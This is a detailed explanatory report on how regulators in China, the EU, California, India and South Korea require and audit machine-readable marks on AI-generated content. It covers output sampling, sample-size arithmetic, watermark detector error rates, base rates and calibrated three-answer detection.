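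Under the standard, providers should write the values mainly in single-byte characters. This rules out Chinese script for most purposes, so the natural way to enter a company is by a code. TC260 adopted rules for these codes in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*.

A picture with a valid Content Credentials manifest but no AIGC field would fail this inspection, even though the manifest is much harder to forge. The Chinese record needs no signature. Providers may put one in ReservedCode1, but the example in an annex to the standard is 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of an ordinary hash. If a provider stores only a hash made without a secret key, anyone who edits the other entries can compute a new one.

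The inspector's finding is strong because the file came straight from the service. If the picture had come from a website, a missing metadata field would prove much less, since many sites delete metadata on upload. A missing visible label is harder to interpret in a picture from an unknown user, who may have asked for an unlabelled copy. The inspector would have to request the provider's logs to find out.

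### Chinese enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC announced its first large labelling action against apps on 25 November 2025, less than three months after the rule took effect. The law firm Bird & Bird lists the faults in its newsletter, *China TMT*. Some providers had put no visible label on their output or left it out of exported files. Others had omitted the metadata label, which must contain three items of information, or put it in the wrong place. Some platforms had not checked for metadata labels, had not shown a notice beside AI content, had not added their own details to the file, or had not given users a way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the companies, set deadlines for correction, and removed some apps from stores or took them offline.

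These faults closely match the requirements in the Measures and the standard. Inspectors could have found nearly all of them by using the apps and opening the files, and none concerns a detector's accuracy.

In April 2026 the CAC said inspections had found labelling failures in three products of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. It mentions neither a fine for the company nor the number of files the inspectors examined.

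Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) gives the clearest account of a single case. A small company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside the messaging service WeChat. Inspectors found that the program showed no visible label, wrote no label in the metadata and added none when users exported files. The authorities ordered it offline. It had also skipped a required safety assessment, so the missing labels may not have been the only reason for such a severe penalty.

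The CAC's campaigns involve far larger numbers, but these are a poor guide to how well providers mark their output:

- In February 2026 TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign over unlabelled AI content. These cases concerned people who posted content, including fabricated stories and impersonations, not the companies whose systems produced it.
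- In the two months to July 2026, platforms corrected or added labels on short videos about 1.275 million times, according to Xinhua's *短视频内容标注不规范 中央网信办从严处置一批账号* (2026). That drive also covered staged scenes with no AI in them.
- From April to early July 2026, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in the first phase of a campaign on the misuse of AI. Securities Times' *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置* lists missing labels as one target, alongside unregistered models, weak content filters and poisoned training data. It gives no separate figure for labelling.
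- By early September, the second phase had added 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC's summary of that phase is mostly about false, violent or sexual content.

Local offices used different methods to look for violations in the first phase. Beijing combined platform self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips. Jiangsu opened a complaints window with missing AI labels as one of five categories. Guangdong used automated inspections followed by human review and visits to companies. At the national level, the CAC's statement on the first phase mentions a special channel for public complaints about AI apps.

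App stores now also check compliance. Huawei's store added a check of labelling and of whether developers had registered their AI services, Securities Times reports. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were all retesting samples of apps already in their stores, which goes beyond the document check that the Measures require.

Companies can also have their procedures assessed. CFEII's *人工智能生成合成内容标识管理能力要求* (2025), a voluntary standard from a Chinese trade association, is written partly for independent assessors. It covers how a company organises its labelling, applies the technology, controls quality and handles labels over their lifetime. Such an assessment mainly examines management, so a good result would not replace testing the files.

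### California, India and South Korea

Other governments have chosen different combinations of visible labels, hidden data and detection tools, and several more are drafting laws. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* mentions plans in France and Romania.

**California.** The state passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. It took effect at the beginning of August 2026, the same weekend as the EU's rule, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. In its original form, the Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and, as Young and colleagues note, give the public a tool that detects content from their systems.

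The detection tools the Act requires were still missing two weeks after it took effect, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*.

California's SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective immediately, removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance data and licensees. An auditor therefore has to know whether an output dates from before or after that day and, if before, how many monthly users the system had. A 2025 amendment had already extended the Act to large online platforms, sites that host AI models,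 and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

California has no agency that inspects AI marks. Under the 2024 Act, the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue a provider for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Thirty days without the hidden disclosure would cost a provider $150,000, a serious sum for a start-up but not for a large AI company.

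**India** amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Young and colleagues describe a 2025 draft that would have required a label covering 10% of an image's surface or a recording's duration. The final version dropped that figure. Services that let people create synthetic audio or visual content must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove either. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer.

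The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology oversees these rules. A service that ignores them can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post, but the rules set no fixed fine for a missing mark. Losing that protection matters much more to a social network than to a company that only sells an image generator.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must indicate that its output is AI-generated. The implementing decree lets them label the output with a mark that only software can read, if they also tell the user at least once in words. Realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise.

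South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate violations of the AI Basic Act and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A provider that omits the mark will probably receive an order first and face a fine only if it disobeys. The Act does not prescribe a file format, so an inspector must ask each provider which mark it uses and how to read it.

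### A fixed format or a performance standard

China's metadata rule is the clearest example of a fixed format. A single file obtained directly from the service is enough to establish a violation if it has no AIGC field. Two inspectors who open the same file will reach the same answer, and they don't need a secret key or a detector from the provider. A script could check thousands of files in the time a person needs for ten. The ease of these checks is presumably why local offices have been able to bring cases against companies as small as the one in Sichuan.

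The EU's requirement that marking be effective, robust and reliable is a performance standard, which an auditor can only test statistically. Watermark detectors miss many marked texts, especially short ones, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about a provider from a single negative result. The auditor needs a large sample, a way to run the detector and an agreed passing threshold. Article 50 provides little of this. Nemecek and colleagues point out that it requires neither a shared test protocol nor an independent audit, and that it lets providers control the interfaces people use to detect their marks. Without a shared protocol, two competent laboratories could test the same chatbot on passages of different lengths and report very different results.

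A performance standard has the advantage of addressing the public's need to recognise AI content after it has left the provider. A field check does not test whether they can. A Chinese provider could pass every inspection of fresh files even if most copies of its pictures in circulation carried no mark because people had taken screenshots or a website had deleted the metadata. The provider would have no legal reason to add a watermark that survives screenshots and metadata removal.

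A field check also cannot show that an entry is true. Anyone with a metadata editor can put the code of a well-known AI company into a genuine news photograph and set Label to 1. A platform that follows the Measures would then tell its viewers that AI made the photograph. The Measures prohibit such forgery, but someone would have to ask the named provider whether it issued that reference number to uncover it.

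The EU and Chinese systems differ less sharply in practice. Signatories of the EU Code promise signed metadata as well as a watermark, and an auditor can check the metadata field by field, much as in China. California also lists the required contents of its hidden disclosure. China's format rule includes a performance duty, since platforms must flag content with "traces" of AI generation even when it has no label. The Measures don't define those traces or set an acceptable error rate, so an inspector can check that a platform looks for them but has no standard for judging how well it does so.

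*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) reports that neither system requires anyone to check whether detection works equally well for different languages, types of cultural content or groups of people. This matters little for metadata checks, because the AIGC field is the same whatever language the content is in, but the accuracy of watermark detection and of the platforms' search for traces depends on the content. An auditor who tested a chatbot's watermark only in English could pass a provider whose marks are much harder to detect in Latvian.

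## Can a regulator check for marks by sampling outputs?

The most direct audit is to use a provider's product as a customer would, save the outputs and check them for marks. This already works fairly well for images, audio and documents, because anyone can read signed metadata and several large companies have opened their watermark detectors to the public. For chatbot text, the auditor has to use a detector that the provider controls and correct for the marks it misses.

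### Collecting the outputs

EU authorities may work under a cover identity, which makes it harder for a provider to treat the test accounts differently. The auditor writes prompts that clearly trigger the marking duty, such as requests for a realistic photograph or a 400-word essay, and leaves out translations, code and one-line answers. To reflect how people use the product, the sample should cover the website, the phone app and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), on free and paid plans and in several languages.

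Saving an output the wrong way can delete the metadata that marks it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators. Some had no download button, so the researchers had to save those images in other ways, which may have deleted metadata that the provider had added. An auditor should use the provider's own download function where one exists, keep the original file unchanged, and record its hash along with the time, account, country, model and settings.

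The country an auditor connects from matters because companies mark different things in different places. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so essays collected from Zurich or London would be unmarked and would not show whether OpenAI complies.

The auditor should also include control items that the provider's system did not make, such as people's own essays and photographs or another company's output. If the auditor submits all the items to the detector in random order, the controls show how often the detector wrongly flags unmarked content.

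### Reading the marks

A regulator can check signed metadata with open software, but checking a watermark requires the provider's own detector, and published code is a poor substitute. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Google and Meta have released code for their watermarks, but it is unclear how closely that code matches what they deploy. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) had to rebuild OpenAI's text detector from a technical report because the company has not released it. The rebuilt detector is useful for studying the method, but without OpenAI's secret key it cannot show whether a particular ChatGPT reply carries the watermark.

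Signatories of the Code normally promise both signed metadata and a watermark in images, so the auditor needs two results for each picture. OpenAI's API reports them separately. For the metadata, it also returns the issuer, the model and the time of generation. Some other detectors may report only that the company's tool made the picture, which could be based on the metadata alone. In that case, the auditor can also submit a copy with the metadata deleted and the pixels unchanged. If the detector still recognises it, the picture has a watermark.

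### What the Code requires of detectors

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out who must be able to use a signatory's detector. Bontcheva and colleagues let companies provide it as a public specification, as software or as an online service, but it must cover every marking technique that the company uses. Several of the details matter to an auditor:

- **Cost.** Detection is free. Companies with fewer than one million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of items, if the detector is expensive to run.
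- **Volume.** Market surveillance authorities, other regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups get free access with no limit on the number of requests.
- **Public access.** If the public may come across the content, the public must be able to use the detector. The restriction to verified experts that the Code allows for free-form text lasts only until the technology improves, and those experts include researchers and the media.
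- **Proof of the result.** A user can download a signed result with a hash of the item, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector.
- **Old marks.** A company that replaces its detector must make sure that the new one still reads earlier marks. If it stops offering its own detector without a replacement, it must hand the old one to the authorities.

The signed result lets an authority prove later which file received which answer. The company has to delete the submitted content straight after the check, so the authority must keep its own copies.

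These rules should also make large audits easier to run. IPTC expects them to let outsiders build automated checkers that work even on images whose metadata is gone. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a common way to send queries or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use. Until then, an auditor may need a different procedure for each company.

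An auditor cannot hold providers outside the Code to these particular terms.

### Which detectors are available now

Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all had public detectors by autumn 2026, according to an overview by EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Anthropic has a public tool for files, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a separate text detector still in private preview.

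| Company | What anyone can check | Text detector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs, on a web page or through a free API with usage limits | By application, for research, academic and similar institutions |
| Anthropic | Signed metadata in files, with a tool that runs in the browser | On request, for regulators, law enforcement, media, researchers and others, and for some business customers |
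| Google | Images, audio and video, by asking Gemini | Not part of the public tool |
| Meta | Images, audio and video, in a preview version | Not part of the public tool |
| TikTok | Images and video, in a preview version | Not part of the public tool |

The public tools also limit file size. Meta's accepts videos of up to 50 MB and TikTok's up to 100 MB, so an auditor may need to compress a long high-resolution clip before checking it, which could weaken the watermark.

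Sampling works least well for text, because the public still has no detector for the watermarks of ChatGPT or Claude. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's SynthID Detector, which the company was testing with journalists, takes images, video and audio. To check the watermark in Gemini's text, a regulator will probably have to ask Google.

OpenAI's access terms look narrower than the Code's. The company limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions, while the Code also provides for access by regulators, the media and fact-checkers. Newsrooms, researchers and regulators must apply for higher limits on OpenAI's image and audio API, with no guarantee of approval, although the Code provides for unlimited use. Market surveillance authorities, unlike independent researchers, can also make a reasoned request for access to signatories' marking and detection solutions,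 which signatories must grant.

### How many outputs to test

Suppose an auditor downloads 300 pictures from an image generator and finds valid signed metadata in all of them. If 1% of the generator's output were unmarked, the chance of drawing 300 marked pictures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the output is unmarked. For any sample with no unmarked items, dividing three by the number of items gives approximately the 95% upper limit on the unmarked share.

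The same calculation gives the sample needed to catch a problem of a given size. If a share *p* of outputs is unmarked, the chance that *n* random outputs include at least one of them is:

Chance of catching a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of outputs without a mark | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

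If a provider fails to mark one picture in twenty, an auditor who checks 59 pictures will very likely find at least one unmarked. If the provider misses only one in a thousand, the auditor needs 2,995 pictures for the same chance. A small authority could generate 59 pictures in an afternoon, but 2,995 would need automation and perhaps a budget for paid accounts.

When some files fail, a regulator can estimate the failure rate from the sample. If 15 of 300 pictures have no mark, the best estimate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Article 50 doesn't set a tolerated share of unmarked outputs, so the regulator has reason to ask about even one unmarked picture obtained directly from the provider. The full sample helps the regulator tell an occasional fault from a provider's failure to implement marking properly.

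### Correcting for a detector that misses marks

These figures assume that the auditor sees every mark that is there. That is reasonable for signed metadata, but a text watermark detector misses many marked passages and wrongly flags a few unmarked ones. The share it flags is therefore a mixture:

Flagged share = (marking rate × true-positive rate) + ((1 − marking rate) × false-positive rate)

Solving for the marking rate gives:

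Marking rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the detector flags 200 of 1,000 chatbot passages, or 20%. Its true-positive rate is 39%, as Nemecek and colleagues measured for short prose, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The marking rate is then (20 − 1) / (39 − 1), or 50%. As a check, 500 marked passages would produce 195 flags and 500 unmarked ones would produce 5, for a total of 200.

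The correction removes the bias but increases chance variation. The plausible range around that 50% is about 43% to 57% with 1,000 passages, and 38% to 62% with 300.

An auditor needs far fewer passages with a better detector. OpenAI's text watermark detector finds about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). To estimate a fully compliant chatbot's marking rate to within five percentage points, an auditor would need about 400 passages with a detector that finds 80% of marked passages and about 2,500 with one that finds 39%.

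The formula needs accurate error rates, and those depend on the text. In a separate test, OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and measured detection in each language at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI could raise detection in the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark. At the original strength, though, an auditor who applied the 80% detection rate to Romanian text would estimate that a provider had marked only 52% of its passages when it had marked all of them.

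The auditor therefore needs error rates for the same kind of text as the sample. The false-positive rate can come from the controls. Measuring the true-positive rate requires passages known to have the watermark, which an outsider usually can't get. OpenAI partly solves this by letting API customers turn the text watermark on or off for supported models. An auditor with access to the detector could generate 500 passages with the watermark and 500 without, then measure both rates. These rates might not apply to ChatGPT, since OpenAI can adjust the strength of the watermark.

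For some text, no sample is large enough in practice. Nemecek and colleagues found that the detector flagged marked and unmarked computer programs about equally often, which puts the formula's denominator close to zero. If the detector flagged 3% of marked programs and 1% of unmarked ones, a one-point change in the flagged share would move the estimated marking rate by 50 points. Auditors avoid this problem with code because it is exempt, but very short or formulaic prose can cause it too.

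### Why the sample has to be divided into groups

A marking fault tends to affect everything from one model, export format or interface rather than random outputs, so a sample from the main website could be fully marked while another route produced no marks. Auditors therefore divide the sample into groups, or strata, and test each one.

A regulator can use providers' documentation to decide which outputs to sample. Anthropic lists six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when an API customer changes certain settings that control word choice. An auditor who tested those models only with the standard settings would miss this problem. The platform also matters, because Anthropic adds Content Credentials only on platforms where Claude can create files.

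Text watermarking in OpenAI's API is off unless the customer turns it on. OpenAI marks images and audio generated through the API, except those from a few models it will soon retire. For OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's Azure, marking varies by model and type of content. If a start-up's writing app produces unmarked text from an OpenAI model, the authority should first question the start-up, as the app's provider.

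Whether the user pays can matter too. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible AI labels in nine image generators, five of which let users remove the labels with a checkbox or a paid subscription. Those labels were not machine-readable marks, but an auditor has good reason to check that paid and free users' files carry the same hidden marks.

A high overall marking rate can hide a fault in one output route, such as an app or an API setting. Suppose 95% of a provider's outputs come from its app, which marks everything, and 5% come from an API setting that marks only 40%. The overall marking rate is 97%, although 60% of the outputs from that setting have no mark. A random sample can also miss a small route. If a route accounts for 0.5% of outputs, a random sample of 300 will include none from it about 22% of the time.

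Testing every combination would take too many outputs. Three price plans, four interfaces, 24 languages and two tasks make 576 combinations, and 59 outputs from each would total 33,984. A smaller design spreads 600 outputs evenly, so that each plan gets 200, each interface 150 and each language 25. If all 25 outputs in a language carry a mark, the auditor can rule out only a failure rate above about 11% for that language. The sample is still large enough to detect a route with no marking, and the auditor can collect more outputs wherever a failure turns up.

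An auditor can't calculate the marking rate for a whole service without knowing how much output each route produces, and only the provider has those figures. Separate results for each route are more useful than an overall rate because they show the provider what to fix.

### What tests of deployed systems have found

The largest published survey of marking in image generators predates the duty. Rijsbosch and colleagues chose 50 popular systems through Google searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They generated at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the metadata, ran the images through the Content Credentials checker and tried the two watermark detectors they could obtain. They also searched the companies' documentation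 and code for mentions of marking.

They reported machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Five of those marked only some images, so 14 systems (28%) marked their output consistently in the test.

| Type of system | Tested | Marks in all images | Marks in some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Apps that use another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 |
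| Models and demos on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between the first row and the others is the most useful finding for a regulator. Large companies marked their own products, but apps that smaller firms built on the same models often lacked the marks. The survey lists the site Leonardo.Ai twice because it offers more than one company's models. Its images had no detectable mark when it used its own model, but some had a watermark when it used models from the developer Black Forest Labs. An audit that tested the site with only one company's models would have reported the wrong result for the other's.

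Two or three images per system can reveal a complete absence of marking but give little information about how often a system marks its images. A generator that marked half its images at random would pass a two-image test a quarter of the time. The survey may also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, and it accepted either a mark that the researchers found or a company's statement that it marked its images. A compliance audit could not accept the statement alone.

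Rijsbosch and colleagues published the survey in March 2025 and wrote that they were not assessing compliance, because the rule did not yet apply. The 38% figure is therefore a baseline rather than a rate of noncompliance.

Testing companies' products gives a more complete picture than reading their announcements. *AI Watermarking* names only Google, Meta and Amazon as companies known to have deployed imperceptible watermarks by September 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found such watermarks in eight systems, six of them from providers that did not disclose using one. Those six systems probably inherited an open-source watermark from the model they ran.

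The first sizeable test after the rules took effect looked at detectors. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS ran 243 tests across 13 companies that make AI images, video or audio. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image made by its own tool.

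That is a poor result, but it doesn't show how many images lacked a mark. A detector can fail to recognise a picture because the provider never marked it or because the detector missed the mark. Both are problems under Article 50, but the provider would have to fix them differently. Checking the signed metadata in the same files with open software would distinguish some of these cases.

The timing also limits what the August test shows about EU law, because the transitional period for older systems was still running and a missing detector was not necessarily a breach. A missing detector was a more immediate problem in California. Indicator used that state's threshold of a million monthly users to choose the companies.

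### Why unmarked content online proves little

An unmarked AI-generated picture on a social network doesn't by itself prove that the provider broke the rule, because an upload, a screenshot or heavy cropping may have removed the mark.

The provider may also never have had a duty to mark the item. A post from last week may contain a picture from 2025, and the legal publisher Conventus Law points out that providers need not mark such old output retroactively. The finder usually cannot be sure which company's system made the item either, since the same open-weight model may run in dozens of apps and on private computers.

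OpenAI and Anthropic list several of these reasons when explaining why a check may find nothing. Companies have an interest in stressing innocent explanations, but most of these explanations are easy to test. For example, anyone can take a screenshot of a marked picture and see that the screenshot lacks the metadata.

Content found online is still useful as a lead. If several unmarked pictures seem to come from the same app, an authority can open an account there, repeat the request with the same model and settings, and download the result directly. An unmarked file from that test has a known source, date and history, so the provider can't blame a social network for removing the mark.

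## How much does a detector's answer prove?

An auditor who downloads an output straight from the provider knows where it came from, but a watermark detector can still give the wrong answer about it. The Code therefore requires signatories to measure how often their detectors make mistakes.

### What the Code asks providers to measure

Measure 3.2 of the Code covers reliability, which Bontcheva and colleagues define as the ability of marking and detection together to tell a system's output from other content. A signatory must measure how accurately its detector finds the mark in unaltered content, and how that accuracy changes with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. The samples must include the signatory's own marked output and other material, possibly from other AI systems. As far as possible, the signatory should test on data it did not use to develop the system.

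The measure calls for "a high level of reliability" and low error rates, as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests, covered short and long texts and reported the results, but the measure sets no numerical threshold for failure.

The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated or manipulated. Read literally, this covers false alarms but not missed marks, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, since Measure 3.2 also covers how accurately the detector finds the mark, but an auditor should still ask for the true-positive and false-positive rates separately.

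### Why a single accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts carry a mark, and a detector flags 39% of the marked texts and 1% of the others. It classifies 39 marked texts and 891 unmarked ones correctly, so its accuracy is 93%, even though it misses 61 of the 100 marks. A program that always answered "no mark" would be 90% accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts carried a mark, that program would be 99% accurate, and the detector would be 98.4% accurate.

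A true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive rate, because a provider can raise both by lowering the detection threshold. A detector that finds 80% of marked texts could be good or nearly worthless, depending on how many unmarked texts it also flags.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, object that this figure averages over all thresholds and obscures the effect of a text's length and subject.

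*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, a watermark on a version of Google's open-weight Gemma model that had an average AUROC of 0.986 across eleven languages. With a single threshold for all the languages, set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of the marked texts. Some unmarked outputs scored so high that the threshold ended up above the score of every marked text. In most of these outputs, the model had drifted out of the prompt's language. Once the researchers removed texts in the wrong language, the detector caught 98.7% of the marked ones.

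Detection rates for the same watermark can also differ widely. The 39% for SynthID-Text comes from two open models at 200 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate. The eleven-language audit, with the same false-positive rate and passages of up to 200 tokens, found average detection rates between 60% and 94% on three chat models, and above 99% on the versions of those models that only continue a text. The two studies used different models and prompts, and perhaps different watermark settings, so a provider that cites a published rate for SynthID-Text gives little evidence about its own product.

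### What a flag means when few texts carry the mark

Even with both error rates in hand, an auditor cannot say how likely it is that a flagged text carries the mark. That also depends on how common marked texts are among those tested, which statisticians call the base rate:

Chance that a flagged text is marked = (base rate × true-positive rate) / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

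If 10% of 1,000 texts carry the mark, the detector that flags 39% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked texts will flag 39 of the 100 marked texts and 9 of the 900 others. Of these 48 flagged texts, 39 (about 81%) carry the mark.

If only 1% of texts carry the mark, a flag is much weaker evidence, even though the detector's error rates are the same. Among 10,000 texts, the detector correctly flags 39 of the 100 marked ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 39 of the 138 flagged texts, or 28%, carry the mark.

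| Share of texts that carry the mark | Chance that a flagged text is marked | Chance that an unflagged text is marked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 38% |
| 10% | 81% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.6% |

The 95% row resembles an audit of a provider that marks almost everything. In such an audit, a flag is almost certainly right, but an unflagged passage still has a 92% chance of carrying the mark. The 1% row is closer to a search through web pages or school essays, where a single flag is weak evidence against an author.

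Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes detection as a way to find the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. A detector cannot calculate that likelihood from the key and the text alone, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common such texts are among those being checked. Delbianco and colleagues say detector reports should never present a score as the probability that AI wrote a text.

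Checking one text against many companies' detectors makes a false flag more likely. If 20 detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and err independently, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked text is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This will matter more once signatories connect their detectors in 2027 and a single query can reach many of them. Delbianco and colleagues recommend that auditors decide before testing how they will correct for repeated tests.

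### A detector with three answers

A detector that can answer only yes or no has to give one of those answers even when both are plausible. Delbianco and colleagues propose three answers instead: watermark supported, watermark not supported, and inconclusive. Google's released detector can already return "uncertain", but the method Delbianco and colleagues propose also attaches a stated error limit to each definite answer.

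The limits concern different mistakes. False attribution means reporting a company's mark in a text that does not have it, and false exclusion means ruling out a mark that is there. The provider first collects texts that it knows to be marked or unmarked from its generation records, and freezes the way the detector calculates scores. It then compares each new text with both groups:

1. Count the unmarked examples that score at least as high as the new text. Add one, and divide by the number of unmarked examples plus one. If the result is at or below the limit for false attribution, rule out "unmarked".
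2. Count the marked examples that score no higher than the new text, and do the same calculation. If the result is at or below the limit for false exclusion, rule out "marked".
3. If only "marked" remains, report that the evidence supports the watermark. If only "unmarked" remains, report that it does not. If both remain, report an inconclusive result.

Suppose a provider has 199 examples of each kind and sets the limits at 1% for false attribution and 10% for false exclusion.

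| New text | Unmarked examples scoring at least as high | Marked examples scoring no higher | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 0, giving 1/200 = 0.5% | 60, giving 61/200 = 30.5% | Supported |
| Middling score | 30, giving 31/200 = 15.5% | 25, giving 26/200 = 13% | Inconclusive |
| Low score | 120, giving 121/200 = 60.5% | 5, giving 6/200 = 3% | Not supported |

Sometimes a text fits neither the marked nor the unmarked group. The detector should then return "inconclusive", and the provider should check for an attack, a changed model version or an unfamiliar kind of text. This result does not prove that anything is wrong. When the two groups score far apart, a marked text with an unusually low score can still score well above the unmarked texts, so the calculation rules out both groups.

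A 1% limit needs at least 99 unmarked examples, because the smallest result the calculation can produce is one divided by one more than the number of examples. With 50 examples that is 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector could not rule out "unmarked" at a 1% limit, however high the score. With 99 it is exactly 1%. Even then, the actual error rate varies with the examples the provider happens to collect. By Delbianco and colleagues' formula, this variation is about one percentage point for 99 examples, as large as the limit itself, so a careful provider would use several hundred.

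The provider needs at least 99 unmarked passages for every group of texts that the detector scores differently. Covering the 24 official EU languages in three length bands would take 72 groups and at least 7,128 unmarked passages, before any division by model version or subject. Delbianco and colleagues allow a provider to merge small groups, but only before calibration begins. A provider that chose the group after seeing a disputed text's score could pick whichever group gave the answer it wanted.

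They set a stricter limit on false attribution because they consider it the more serious mistake, as it would be for a student accused of using a chatbot. In an audit, false exclusion may be more harmful, since it makes a compliant provider look as if it had failed to mark its output. With a 10% limit on false exclusion, 1,000 replies from a provider that marks everything could produce up to about 100 answers of "not supported". An auditor should choose a tighter limit, or at least not count each of those answers as a violation.

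### What the simulation found

Delbianco and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial watermark. At each step their program drew two candidate tokens and kept the one that a secret key favoured. To imitate editing, it replaced a chosen share of the tokens at random.

When the calibration examples matched the texts under test, average error rates stayed close to their limits. False attribution averaged 0.9% to 1.1% against a 1% limit, and false exclusion averaged 9.4% to 10% against a 10% limit. Heavier editing led to more inconclusive answers but few wrong ones. Among marked texts of 1,600 tokens, the share with a supported watermark fell from 88% when unedited to 3% when 40% of tokens were replaced, while inconclusive answers rose from 12% to 88%.

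Entropy also made a large difference. With 1,600 tokens, 15% of them replaced, 5% of results were inconclusive when the artificial model had more choice at each step, and 52% when it had less. A provider that reports detection by length alone would hide that gap.

The method failed badly when the calibration examples did not match the texts being tested. When the researchers calibrated the detector on unedited texts and then tested it on marked texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly ruled out a watermark in 80% to 99.8% of them, depending on the group. If a provider calibrates its detector on fresh output, the detector can therefore work well when an auditor tests fresh output but give wrong answers with high confidence about text from the web. Delbianco and colleagues want each report to state whether the text falls within the calibration conditions, and the detector to answer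 "inconclusive" if it does not.

These percentages do not predict how well the detectors for Gemini or Claude would perform. The simulation used one tournament round, while SynthID-Text generally uses 30, and its choices at each step lacked the long-range structure of real language. It included no paraphrasing, translation, insertion or deletion. The calibration texts and most of the test texts came from the same program, which guarantees a match that a real provider would have to work to achieve. The problem of mismatched calibration extends beyond this simulation, because editing lowers the score of any watermark of this kind, and a detector calibrated on higher scores will misclassify marked text as unmarked.

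### The 200-token rule

The Code requires watermarking of free-form text only above 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, because its glossary treats anything shorter as "very short text". Bontcheva and colleagues explain that current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, though detection may be less reliable than for very long texts. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

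In the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector reported a supported watermark for only 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it reported a supported watermark for 90%. A provider can therefore mark a short reply as required and still leave a mark that nobody can reliably detect.

Detection rates for real watermarks vary at 200 tokens. OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of unedited English passages of that length, which fits the description "basic reliability" reasonably well. The open-source SynthID-Text result of 39% hardly fits it.

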